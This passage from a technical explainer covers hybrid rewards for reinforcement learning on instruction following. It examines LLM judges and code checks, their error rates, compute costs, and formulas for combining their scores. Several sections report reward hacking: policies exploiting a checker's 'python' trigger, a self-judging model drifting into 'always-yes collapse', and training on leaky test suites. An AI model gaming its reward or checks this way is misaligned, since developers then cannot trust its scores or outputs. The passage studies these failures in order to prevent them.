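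| Judge and format | Correct cases approved (%) | Incorrect cases rejected (%) | IFEval score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, single verdict | 47.7 | 66.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 87.3 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, single verdict | 55.2 | 70.9 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 86.0 | 71.2 | 85.0 |

Training on the exact programs raised the model's score from 73.9 to 88.9. The checklist raised the score by 3.4 points with the smaller judge and made little difference with the larger one. Each score comes from the best run in a sweep of learning rates, so the single verdict's 0.6-point lead in the last two rows is only weak evidence that it works better.

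The approval rates exaggerate the checklist's advantage, because a judge has to get several requirements right at once to approve a whole response. If the smaller judge's decisions on each item were independent, it would fully approve a response that satisfies three items 67 percent of the time, which is still well above 47.7 percent. Some of the remaining gap may come from the judge considering content that the programs ignore. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a response ending with a set phrase. A response naming *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs, but a judge might reject it because it considers them political fiction. The measurement counts this rejection as an error, although it can be useful in training.

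With five requirements and the smaller judge's error rates, the inequality holds for letters that meet two requirements or fewer. It fails for letters that meet three or four, and for these the single verdict is closer to the ideal update. Training still went better with the checklist, possibly because partial credit favours the better letters even when no letter in the group meets all five requirements.

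The quality of the checklist also matters. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1 with checklists from the untrained policy, 82.4 with checklists from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the true list of requirements. With the larger judge, the scores were 81.0, 84.0 and 86.6, so a weak checklist lowered the score less.

All these requirements are checkable, so the results are only indirect evidence about warmth or persuasiveness. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives a few open-ended examples. A judge with nearly the same template but no checklist gave the garbled Spanish translation 100 points, while the checklist judge gave it 0. However, both judges gave low scores to an answer about dyspraxia in the fire service that lapsed into Chinese, 0 without the checklist and 13.6 with it.

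### When the policy judges itself

Developers can avoid paying for a separate judge by having the policy score its own responses, which is also an option when no stronger model is available. A frozen copy of the starting policy proved too weak a judge. Training with it and DeepSeek-R1's checklists left the policy's IFEval score at 73.8 after 200 steps. Dash and colleagues also tried using the same parameters to write and judge responses, so that every update changed both abilities. The IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 within 400 steps.

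They attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves almost every item whether or not the response meets it. An update can raise the reward by improving the letters or by making the judge more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. A shared model is also likely to overrate the kinds of response it writes most readily. Once nearly every letter receives full marks, the training signal disappears.

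Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, has three parts:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each item several times, and the share of yes votes determines whether the item passes.
- **Training as a judge.** The model also practises judging on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. With eight votes, six or more yes votes label an item as met and three or fewer label it as violated. Training leaves out items with four or five.
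- **A penalty on approval.** When a response fails at least one item, training lowers the probability of the yes votes that the response received.

The penalty also discourages some correct answers, such as a yes for warmth when a letter has a warm tone but omits the career break. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better. With three votes and only the labelled examples, the score was 74.8 under the larger penalty and 75.6 under the smaller one. Adding recent responses raised it to 76.3, and eight votes raised it to 77.0.

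These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse run lasted 400, so they don't show that the remedy prevents a later collapse. The gain of about three points is also far below the gain of about ten from 500 steps of training with the separate 20-billion-parameter judge. The method also needs items with known labels. A program can supply these for IFEval's requirements, but people or a stronger judge would have to supply them for a requirement such as a warm tone.

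### What judging costs

During training, VerIF's policy can't learn from a batch until the judge has scored it. Each batch has 32 prompts with 16 responses each, or 512 responses. With QwQ-32B running on eight H800 GPUs and judging each response in one call, scoring a batch took about 180 seconds, roughly 80 percent of the time for a training step. VerInstruct averages nearly five open-ended requirements per instruction, so judging them separately would take about 2,500 calls per batch, although each call could be shorter.

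Weng and colleagues judge each criterion separately and score 512 responses per step. With a reward based only on rules, a step took 313 seconds. Adding Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge raised this to 563 seconds, including 247 for scoring. Scoring responses while the policy was still generating others cut the step to 449 seconds, and switching to the faster Qwen3-30B-A3B cut it to 337, which is 7.7 percent longer than with rules alone. These figures measure waiting time, not total computation, because the judge ran on separate hardware. The researchers also turn off the judge's reasoning for criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, which had no noticeable effect on reward quality in their preliminary trials.

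RLCF, which uses DPO, does its judging before training starts. The judging still took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training on the resulting pairs took about three. The researchers repeated the procedure with fewer samples per score.

| Samples per score | Grading time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Using five samples instead of 25 cut the time by more than half. Models trained with any of these sample counts did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains were less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and results for content and situation constraints dropped significantly. The researchers conclude that a noisy score is often good enough, but that difficult, ambiguous requirements benefit from a steadier one. The career-break requirement is probably one of these, so using fewer samples could weaken the signal where a hybrid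 reward relies most on the judge.

### Distilling a smaller judge

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also reduces the computation needed for judging. Peng and colleagues used it to build IF-Verifier-7B, a substitute for QwQ-32B. They generated 20,000 more instructions in the same way as VerInstruct and added complex instructions from WildChat and Infinity Instruct, a large public collection of training examples. For each instruction, they sampled a response from one of six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which exposes the small judge to responses of different styles and quality.

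QwQ-32B then examined each response step by step and decided whether it met the requirements. This produced about 130,000 examples, each with an instruction, a response and QwQ's written assessment. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these examples for two passes. The small model learned to reproduce QwQ's reasoning and verdicts, including any mistakes.

IF-Verifier-7B needs about 120 seconds per batch on a single H800, one-twelfth of the GPU time QwQ needs, and more GPUs would shorten that time. The fine-tuning was necessary, because with the original 7B model as the judge, rewards started higher but grew little during training. With IF-Verifier-7B, rewards followed a similar course to those with QwQ. Policies trained with the small judge performed nearly as well as those trained with QwQ, though they scored lower on most benchmarks.

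## How accurate code checks and judges are

Before training any model with VerIF, Peng and colleagues compared code checks and judges on IFBench (Peng), where a grader must pick the better of two responses.

### VerIF's pilot test

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built the benchmark from 500 short requests. GPT-4o wrote requirements for each request and worked three to five of them into the request's wording. Removing requests with internal contradictions left 444. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses to each, and an automated procedure picked one that met every requirement and one that didn't. In 264 of the 444 pairs, the worse response breaks only one requirement.

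The table shows how often each grader picked the better response, depending on what the worse one got wrong.

| Grader | Breaks only checkable requirements (%) | Breaks only open-ended requirements (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Judge, QwQ-32B | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

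Three of the four graders score below the 50 percent expected from random guessing overall, probably because ties counted as failures. Peng and colleagues don't state how they counted ties, but the 13.2 percent for code strongly suggests this. If the worse response breaks only open-ended requirements, both responses meet all the checkable ones, and correct code gives them the same score. Counting each tie as half a success would put code near 50 percent.

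Random guessing then scores at most 25 percent, rather than 50, because a grader that passes each response at random with probability p prefers the right one with probability p(1 − p). If the judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts, as VerIF's judge does in training, QwQ's 31.5 percent is somewhat better than guessing and its 48.1 percent is much better. Even Qwen's 19.7 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a judge that approved nine in ten responses regardless of content would score 9 percent.

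Code looks good beside the judges in the first column, but it still failed on about two pairs in five, whereas perfect checks would score 100 percent. The researchers found nearly no errors in the programs for VerInstruct, but each of those programs starts from a separately written requirement. In the benchmark, GPT-4o had blended the requirements into the request, so a model first had to extract them, and code can't catch violations of a requirement that the extraction missed. Some format requirements are also hard to program, and the benchmark's labels may contain errors. The pilot doesn't separate these causes.

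Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge did poorly on length and keywords because of an inherent weakness in counting. That could explain errors on word limits, but the benchmark's length category also includes required opening phrases, and its keyword category includes forbidden words, which both involve little counting. Reasoning step by step seems to help with checkable requirements, where QwQ beat Qwen by almost 12 points. On open-ended requirements, the two models differed by at most a dozen pairs.

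*Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested on the same benchmark, adds code-check results to the score of a conventional reward model, whose fine-grained scores rarely tie. When Peng and colleagues replaced the code checks with a direct score from a language model, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 60.4 percent in the version based on GPT-4o mini and from 66.9 to 57.2 percent in one based on small open models. Because this result depends less on ties, it suggests that the scoring rule does not fully explain code's advantage on checkable requirements.

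### Do better judges make code unnecessary?

The judges in the pilot date from 2024 and early 2025. Weng and colleagues tested newer ones on RewardBench 2, whose PreciseIF category covers following precise instructions. Their full hybrid reward raised the PreciseIF score from 34.4 to 53.8 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, and from 61.8 to 71.0 percent with the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A random choice among four responses would score 25 percent.

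These gains reflect both a rubric and code checks, which the full reward adds to the judge's overall score. The researchers' ablations, which remove one component at a time, show how much the code checks contribute.

| Judge's scores in the reward | Qwen3-30B-A3B, without and with code | Gain | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without and with code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 34.4 → 46.6 | 12.2 | 61.8 → 66.4 | 4.6 |
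| Rubric | 41.7 → 51.8 | 10.1 | 54.4 → 59.6 | 5.2 |
| Both | 44.2 → 53.8 | 9.6 | 68.3 → 71.0 | 2.7 |

Adding code checks last accounts for about half of the total gain with the weaker judge (9.6 of 19.4 points) and less than a third with the stronger one (2.7 of 9.2). This is partly because the stronger judge leaves fewer errors to correct, but code checks also remove a smaller share of those errors (9 percent in the last row, compared with 17 percent with the weaker judge).

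A better judge reduces the advantage of code, at least between these two models, but whether it eventually disappears is an open question. General ability is also a poor guide to how well a model judges whether responses follow precise instructions. GPT-4.1 scores 72.3 percent on RewardBench 2 as a whole but 39.7 on PreciseIF, well below the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Outside PreciseIF, code makes almost no difference, though it lowers the factuality scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

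Code also makes the reward more stable. Weng and colleagues took 100 VerInstruct prompts with 16 responses each and scored every group ten times, with and without the code component. Adding code reduced the share of advantages that changed sign between scorings from 18.6 to 11.8 percent. When the sign changes, training could reinforce a response under one scoring and discourage it under another. Code also reduced how often a response outranked one that had passed more checks, from 14.8 to 3.1 percent of comparisons. This second drop is partly circular, because the same checks are used both to compute the reward and to judge whether the ranking is correct.

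### Lenient and strict errors

How often a grader picks the better response doesn't show whether it is too lenient or too strict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on individual rubric criteria. It compared five judges with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

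| Judge | Medical: wrongly approved (%) | Medical: wrongly rejected (%) | Science: wrongly approved (%) | Science: wrongly rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All five judges wrongly approve more often than they wrongly reject, and the weakest, which is also Weng and colleagues' weaker judge, makes almost no wrong rejections. The paper calls these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they add up to 100 percent with the rate of agreement, so they are shares of all verdicts. The share of violated criteria that a judge approves must therefore be higher than its reported false-positive rate. If half of the medical criteria were violated, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B would approve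 74 percent of those. Some of the stronger judges' apparent errors may also be errors by the three-member panel used as the standard, since its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

Code checks can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the direction of the error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected notation. On the benchmark MATH-500, one such program rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Tests of computer programs tend to err by accepting incorrect programs,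 because they cover only some of the possible inputs, and the cover letter's bullet check has the same weakness.

A judge's error rate also depends on the responses it grades. In one study in the review, a judge without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. An error rate measured before training may therefore understate the judge's errors on responses the policy writes later, although Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

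### What errors do to the reward

Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that a violated requirement passes, and m the false-negative rate, the probability that a satisfied requirement fails. A satisfied requirement then passes with probability 1 − m and a violated one with probability f. The expected difference in reward is

(1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

With perfect checking, the difference would be 1. If f = 0.2 and m = 0.05, it shrinks to 0.75. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same result as an equation for the expected reward:

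expected reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the constant f, so only the factor 1 − f − m affects the direction and size of the update. If this factor is zero, the reward contains no information about the requirement, and if it is negative, training favours violations. On MATH-500, the factor is about 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the judge.

The same factor helps explain the pilot test. For a single requirement, a grader scores the better response strictly higher with probability (1 − m)(1 − f) and strictly lower with probability mf. The difference is 1 − f − m. A judge with f = 0.65 and m = 0.1 would score the better response higher in 31.5 percent of pairs, like QwQ on checkable requirements, and lower in only 6.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Such a judge is very lenient, but its factor is 0.25, so a model could still learn from its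 scores.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes false positives especially harmful when good responses are rare. Suppose one letter in ten meets a requirement. In a large group with perfect checking, the average advantages of good and bad letters differ by 3.3. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.05, the difference falls to 1.7, about half, whereas the factor alone would reduce it only to three quarters. The false positives add variation to the rewards without helping to identify the good letters. This may partly explain a result in Gupta and Joshi's review for models that learned to write programs under artificially corrupted rewards. With the factor fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

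Errors accumulate when a response must pass every check. Take six requirements, close to VerInstruct's average of 6.2, and the same error rates. If errors on different requirements are independent, the probabilities are:

- all six met: 0.95⁶ = 73.5 percent
- one violated: 0.95⁵ × 0.2 = 15.5 percent
- two violated: 0.95⁴ × 0.2² = 3.3 percent

A perfect response therefore fails at least one check more than a quarter of the time, even though each check wrongly rejects only one satisfied requirement in 20. Early in training, false positives can be the larger problem. If a tenth of the responses are perfect and the rest each violate one requirement, about 65 percent of the responses that pass every check are flawed.

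The independence assumption is doubtful because a letter full of Markdown can mislead several code checks at once, and a judge's errors can also occur together. If all false negatives occurred together, the perfect response would pass 95 percent of the time instead of 73.5 percent. Adding more judges doesn't guarantee independence either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

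Developers who know f and m can correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract f from the observed reward and divide the result by 1 − f − m. In the example, a pass becomes 1.07 and a fail becomes −0.27, which average 1 for satisfied requirements and 0 for violated ones. GRPO's normalization would cancel this adjustment for a reward of 0 or 1, so the researchers use the corrected value in place of the advantage. Their second correction needs only m, which they estimate by having a small language model re-examine a random sample of rejected answers. Both corrections improved training on mathematics problems. The estimate depends on the language model accepting correct answers that the program wrongly rejects. This is plausible for equivalent fractions such as "12/36" and "1/3", but much less plausible for word counts, where the judge is less accurate than the program.

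### Random errors and systematic errors

Cai and colleagues' equation assumes that f and m are the same for every prompt and response. Errors are random in this sense if their probability depends only on whether the response meets the requirement, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as punctuation or a particular phrase. A judge that occasionally misreads the tone of a letter for no consistent reason makes random errors. A word counter that treats "break—an" as one word makes systematic errors, because it undercounts every letter with unspaced dashes.

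Random errors weaken the signal but don't consistently raise the reward for any particular kind of bad letter, so they largely average out over many responses. Training can tolerate many errors if the policy can't exploit them. In an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when trained without reversals. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for only 30 percent of the questions.

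A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic false positive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". When the trigger always worked, the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under correct checking. When it worked 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally, because correct answers earned a reward more reliably. Systematic errors are therefore most dangerous when they are consistent, as errors in code checks always are.

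### Training on a leaky test suite

Those errors were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. The same wrong program passes every time, so repeated sampling doesn't average the error out. A later project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

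Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five runs each. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the damage to the model was too small to detect. On new tasks, models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, and the upper bound of 0.75 points was below the preregistered margin of 1.5. Results on two other model families were broadly similar.

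Some rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were correct, since those tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 such cases from the first model and confirmed 47.57 percent as wrong. The audit was exploratory, with a 95 percent interval of 36.4 to 60.5 percent. The share of false positives was already at its long-term level in the first training steps, and the untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that training probably rewarded mistakes the model was already making rather than teaching it to look for gaps in the tests.

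A consistent error is thus not always harmful, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps. But models could more easily learn to exploit errors in checks for written instructions. Unspaced dashes lower a response's measured word count for every prompt with a word limit, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one task rarely helps with another.

Zhang's method for finding weak tests before training could also work for such checks. It samples 16 programs per task from the starting model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. This count closely tracked the tasks on which false positives later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80). For the cover letter, developers could sample letters from the starting model, run two different word counters on them and read the letters on which the counters disagree.

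## Combining the two signals into one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each letter the model writes, but a hybrid grader produces several results. The rule that combines them determines how far a warm tone can make up for breaking the word limit.

Take a new group of four cover letters, and assume that every verdict is correct.

| Letter | At most 150 words | Rotterdam twice | No bullets | Warm tone | Career break |
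|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The next table gives each letter's reward under seven rules, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two all-or-nothing results | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) |
| Product of two all-or-nothing results | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
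| Mean of the two pass fractions | 0.50 (−0.98) | 0.83 (+1.26) | 0.75 (+0.70) | 0.50 (−0.98) |
| Mean over the five requirements | 0.60 (−0.30) | 0.80 (+0.90) | 0.80 (+0.90) | 0.40 (−1.51) |
| The same, with checkable requirements counted twice | 0.75 (+0.39) | 0.75 (+0.39) | 0.88 (+0.91) | 0.25 (−1.69) |
| Judge's pass fraction, but only if all checks pass | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.50 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |
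| Mandatory rules first | 3.00 (+0.40) | 2.99 (+0.39) | 3.50 (+0.91) | 0.99 (−1.69) |

### All-or-nothing results

VerIF reduces each signal to a single bit before merging:

reward = F(code, judge)

Here "code" is 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise, and "judge" is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets every open-ended requirement. Peng and colleagues allow F to be either the average or the product of the two scores, and they used the average in training. Both versions give the full reward only to a response that does everything the user asked. The product gives every other response 0, while the average gives 0.5 to a response that satisfies only one grader.

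Each letter passes exactly one of the two graders, so all four get the same reward, which is 0.5 with the average and 0 with the product. GRPO therefore gets no training signal from the group, even though letters A and D differ on all five requirements.

Multiplying the two signals gives no training signal for a prompt when none of its responses satisfies both graders. VerIF samples 16 responses per prompt. If one response in 20 satisfies both graders, 44 percent of these groups contain no such response. If one in 100 does, the figure rises to 85 percent. Averaging the signals leaves fewer groups without a training signal because it also separates responses that satisfy one grader from responses that satisfy neither.

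The product is also more sensitive to false negatives. If one grader wrongly fails a complete letter, the reward is zero under the product but half under the average.

### Averages with partial credit

Replacing each bit with the fraction of requirements met makes the letters distinguishable. Letter B passes two of three code checks and both judged requirements, so the mean of its two fractions is (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.83. Averaging the two fractions gives the code checks and the judge half the reward each, however many requirements each covers. Averaging over all five requirements instead weights each requirement equally, so the code checks account for three fifths of the reward and letters B and C tie.

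Weights can break that tie in either direction. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) divides criteria into hard rules and general principles of quality, and gives a hard rule twice the weight of a principle. A judge grades both kinds there, but the formula works equally well with code checks. If the three checkable requirements are the hard rules, letter C leads with 0.88 and letter B falls to 0.75, level with letter A.

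RLCF uses the importance weights from its checklists. If these are 50 for each checkable requirement and 100 for each open-ended one, letter B scores 0.86 and letter C scores 0.71, whereas C ranks above B when checkable requirements get double weight. Such weights can make a strict word limit count for more in one prompt than in another. But they are one model's estimates, and the ranking of letters B and C depends entirely on them.

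For any item with a program, RLCF also averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score. If the judge gives a response with the correct word count 20 points, the item scores 60. If the judge gives 80 points to letter B, which fails the program with 160 words, the item scores 40. A response that passes the program always scores at least 50 on the item, and one that fails scores at most 50, so the judge can't reverse the program's ranking. But it can shrink the gap, here from 100 points to 20.

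A smaller gap lets other items outweigh the word limit. With equal weights and correct scores elsewhere, letter B now averages 88 and letter C 72, although exact counting would give them equal averages. RLCF gives the judge half the score whether or not the program is right. This helps when the program tests the wrong thing, as with the garbled Spanish translation, and hurts when the program is right and the judge can't count.

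To turn the scores into DPO pairs, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* samples two responses per prompt and keeps the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on any single item. The weighted average determines which response is better. The paper justifies the filter as a way to remove pairs that are too similar to be informative, but a pair that passes may still have no clear winner. For example, letters B and C differ by 100 points on the career break, so the pair could pass even if their averages were almost equal.

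### Adding an overall score

Weng and colleagues merge three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

The rubric score s_r is the judge's weighted average over the rubric criteria, s_c is the fraction of code checks passed, and s_g is the judge's overall score for the response. For a prompt without checks, the reward is (s_r + α·s_g)/(1 + α). Putting all three on the same scale keeps the overall score, which the judge gives out of 10, from outweighing the others.

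Suppose the rubric contains only the two open-ended requirements, equally weighted, and the overall scores for letters A to D are 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.43, 0.86, 0.70 and 0.53. Letters A and D tie on the mean of the two fractions, but D gets a higher reward because its overall score is higher.

α decreases linearly during training. The reasoning is that an overall impression helps most early on, while specific criteria matter more once the responses have improved. If α falls from 1 to 0, the code checks and the rubric each grow from a third of the reward to a half. Weng and colleagues didn't systematically compare this schedule with a constant, stepwise or learned weight.

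They also acknowledge that the formula doesn't resolve severe disagreement between its components. With α = 0, a letter gets 0.5 if it passes every code check and fails every judged requirement, if it does the reverse, or if it half satisfies both graders. Disagreement may mean that the letter meets one kind of requirement much better than the other or that one of the graders is wrong, but the average doesn't show that the graders disagreed.

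### Counting the judge only after the checks pass

In all these averages, a high score from the judge can compensate for failed checks. Gating prevents this by ignoring the judge's score unless the response passes the code checks. After a training run went wrong, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommended gating in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*.

They were training a model with 4 billion parameters to write software tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, a short description that tells other models the function's name and parameters. The reward for a tool was

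format score + share of test questions answered correctly + 0.5 × judge's score

One of the program's checks was that the code contained the function named in the schema. If the function was missing, the program stopped the evaluation with a reward of zero, whereas the judge's scoring rules only halved the score. The share of tools that failed the program's checks jumped from 2.6 to 23.9 percent after the fifth training step, and to 28.6 percent one step later.

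Tam and colleagues call the mismatch a "gradient leak". A tool that fails the program's check but gets 0.4 from the judge receives a reward of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the group's average reward is lower than that, training reinforces the tool even though nobody can call it. Their remedy is to set the judge's score to zero whenever the program's result is zero, or to use the judge only to rank tools that pass.

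The leak probably didn't cause this collapse. According to the paper, evaluation of failing tools ended before the judge scored them, so they couldn't have earned the 0.2. A better explanation, also from the paper, is that tools with many helper functions had been scoring well, and the model extended this style until its code no longer contained the function named in the schema. The researchers had also just updated the model that tries out the tools, although its average score on tools that reached it barely changed (5.26 correct answers out of 8, down from 5.44). The case for gating therefore rests on the arithmetic of added rewards, not on a comparison of runs with and without a gate.

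In the simplest version for the cover letter, the reward is the judge's pass fraction if all three checks pass and 0 otherwise. Only letter C gets a reward above 0, and training pushes the policy strongly towards it. Letter A passes every check but still gets 0. An additive reward with a gated judge keeps a separate point for passing the checks, so letter A gets 1, letter C gets 1.5, and letters B and D get 0.

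Under either version, letter B gets no more reward than letter D, even though B's only fault is missing the word limit by ten words. An error in the code does as much harm, because a single check that wrongly fails a letter discards the judge's score. As long as the policy rarely passes all the checks, the judge has almost no influence on training.

### Mandatory rules first

A softer alternative is to count the important requirements and use the judge to order responses with the same count. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, do this in ReVeR, a reward model whose judge can also run code. ReVeR divides criteria into hard rules, which a response must meet to be acceptable, and principles, which it can meet to varying degrees. A rule scores 0 or 1 and a principle scores from 0 to 100:

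reward = number of rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term can't exceed 100/101, so perfect scores on every principle add slightly less to the reward than passing one rule. If the three checkable requirements are the rules, letter A, which is cold and omits the career break, scores 3.00, while letter B, which is warm and persuasive but ten words too long, scores 2.99.

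That outcome depends on which requirements are mandatory. ReVeR doesn't divide requirements by whether code or a judge checks them, so an open-ended requirement can be a rule. If the career break is mandatory and the ban on bullet points is a preference, letters B and C tie at 2.99, ahead of letter A at 2.50 and letter D at 1.50. The formula doesn't treat a requirement as essential just because a program can check it, but it depends on a model correctly identifying which requirements the user would refuse to give up.

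The strict order also has less effect in GRPO than it seems to, because advantages depend on the distances between rewards as well as their order. The rewards for letters A and B differ by only 0.01, so training reinforces the two letters almost equally. The formula is a weighted sum in which each rule has a weight of 1 and the principles share a weight just under 1. With two principles, each counts for about half a rule, so the advantages almost exactly match those from giving checkable requirements double weight. With ten principles, each would count for about a tenth of a rule.

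### Which signal the policy follows

The balance between code and judge depends on the mix of requirements as well as the weights in the formula, so the same formula can balance them differently on different datasets. In VerInstruct, 22 percent of requirements concern length or keywords, so a mean over all requirements would give code 22 percent of the reward if it checked only those. Giving each signal half the reward would raise code's share to 50 percent and make the average check worth about three and a half times as much as an open-ended requirement. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for *STAIF* in which code can check 53 percent of requirements.

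Giving each signal a fixed share of the reward causes problems when a prompt has few requirements of one kind. Under Weng and colleagues' formula with α = 0, if a prompt has only one code check, that check determines half the reward. An error in the check then affects the reward ten times as much as an error in one of ten equally weighted rubric criteria.

The spread of scores within the group matters just as much, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If all the letters pass all the code checks, the code component adds the same amount to every reward and drops out of the advantages, however large its weight, so only the judge's scores affect the update. Training therefore shifts towards the judge as the policy learns to meet the checkable requirements, even though the formula stays the same. Before then, a judge that gives nearly every letter 7 out of 10 contributes little, even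 with a large weight.

Two signals can also cancel each other when averaged. Among the four letters, the code and judge fractions each have a standard deviation of 0.41, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.15 because letters that do well on one tend to do badly on the other (correlation −0.74). *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a theorem that a weighted average of imperfectly correlated groups of criteria varies less than any single group. This holds when the groups vary equally, but averaging a steady signal with a volatile one can produce a result that varies more than the steady signal.

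GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the update but also magnifies noise. A random error of 0.05 in the merged reward is about a third of the standard deviation when that is 0.15, but an eighth when it is 0.41. Weng and colleagues turn this division off, so groups with a small standard deviation produce small updates. This limits the noise but also reduces what the policy learns from small, real differences.

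### Weights that change with the group

If spread determines influence, the weights can take it into account. Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, introduced discriminative variance weighting (DIVA), which gives more weight to checklist items that separate the candidate responses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, state the rule as

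R_i = Σ_j (V_j + ε)·G_ij / Σ_j (V_j + ε)

where G_ij is the score of response i on item j, V_j is the variance of that item's scores across the group, and ε is a small constant. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that pass. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass.

DIVA barely changes the example. The word limit and the career break, which two of the four letters meet, each get a weight of 0.25, and the other items each get 0.19. The rewards are 0.59, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.41. The weights can differ much more in a larger group, where an item that eight of 16 letters pass gets more than four times the weight of one that 15 pass. Items that every letter passes get almost no weight, but they wouldn't affect GRPO's advantages under fixed weights either.

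Cook and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's win rate rose 11.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. DIVA outperformed rewards based on a single overall score and earlier checklist methods. This test provides little evidence about combining code checks with a judge. Using variance as a guide also has two weaknesses when the reward is hybrid.

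Weighting signals by their variance, as DIVA does, has two problems. First, variance can come from errors. If a judge answers a yes-or-no question about warmth at random, its verdicts have a variance near 0.25, the maximum, so DIVA would give them more weight than a reliable check that 15 of 16 letters pass. Second, variance depends on the scoring format. If the judge gives four letters 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for warmth, the variance is 0.0125. A code check that passes two of the four has a variance 20 times as large, simply because it can return only 0 or 1.

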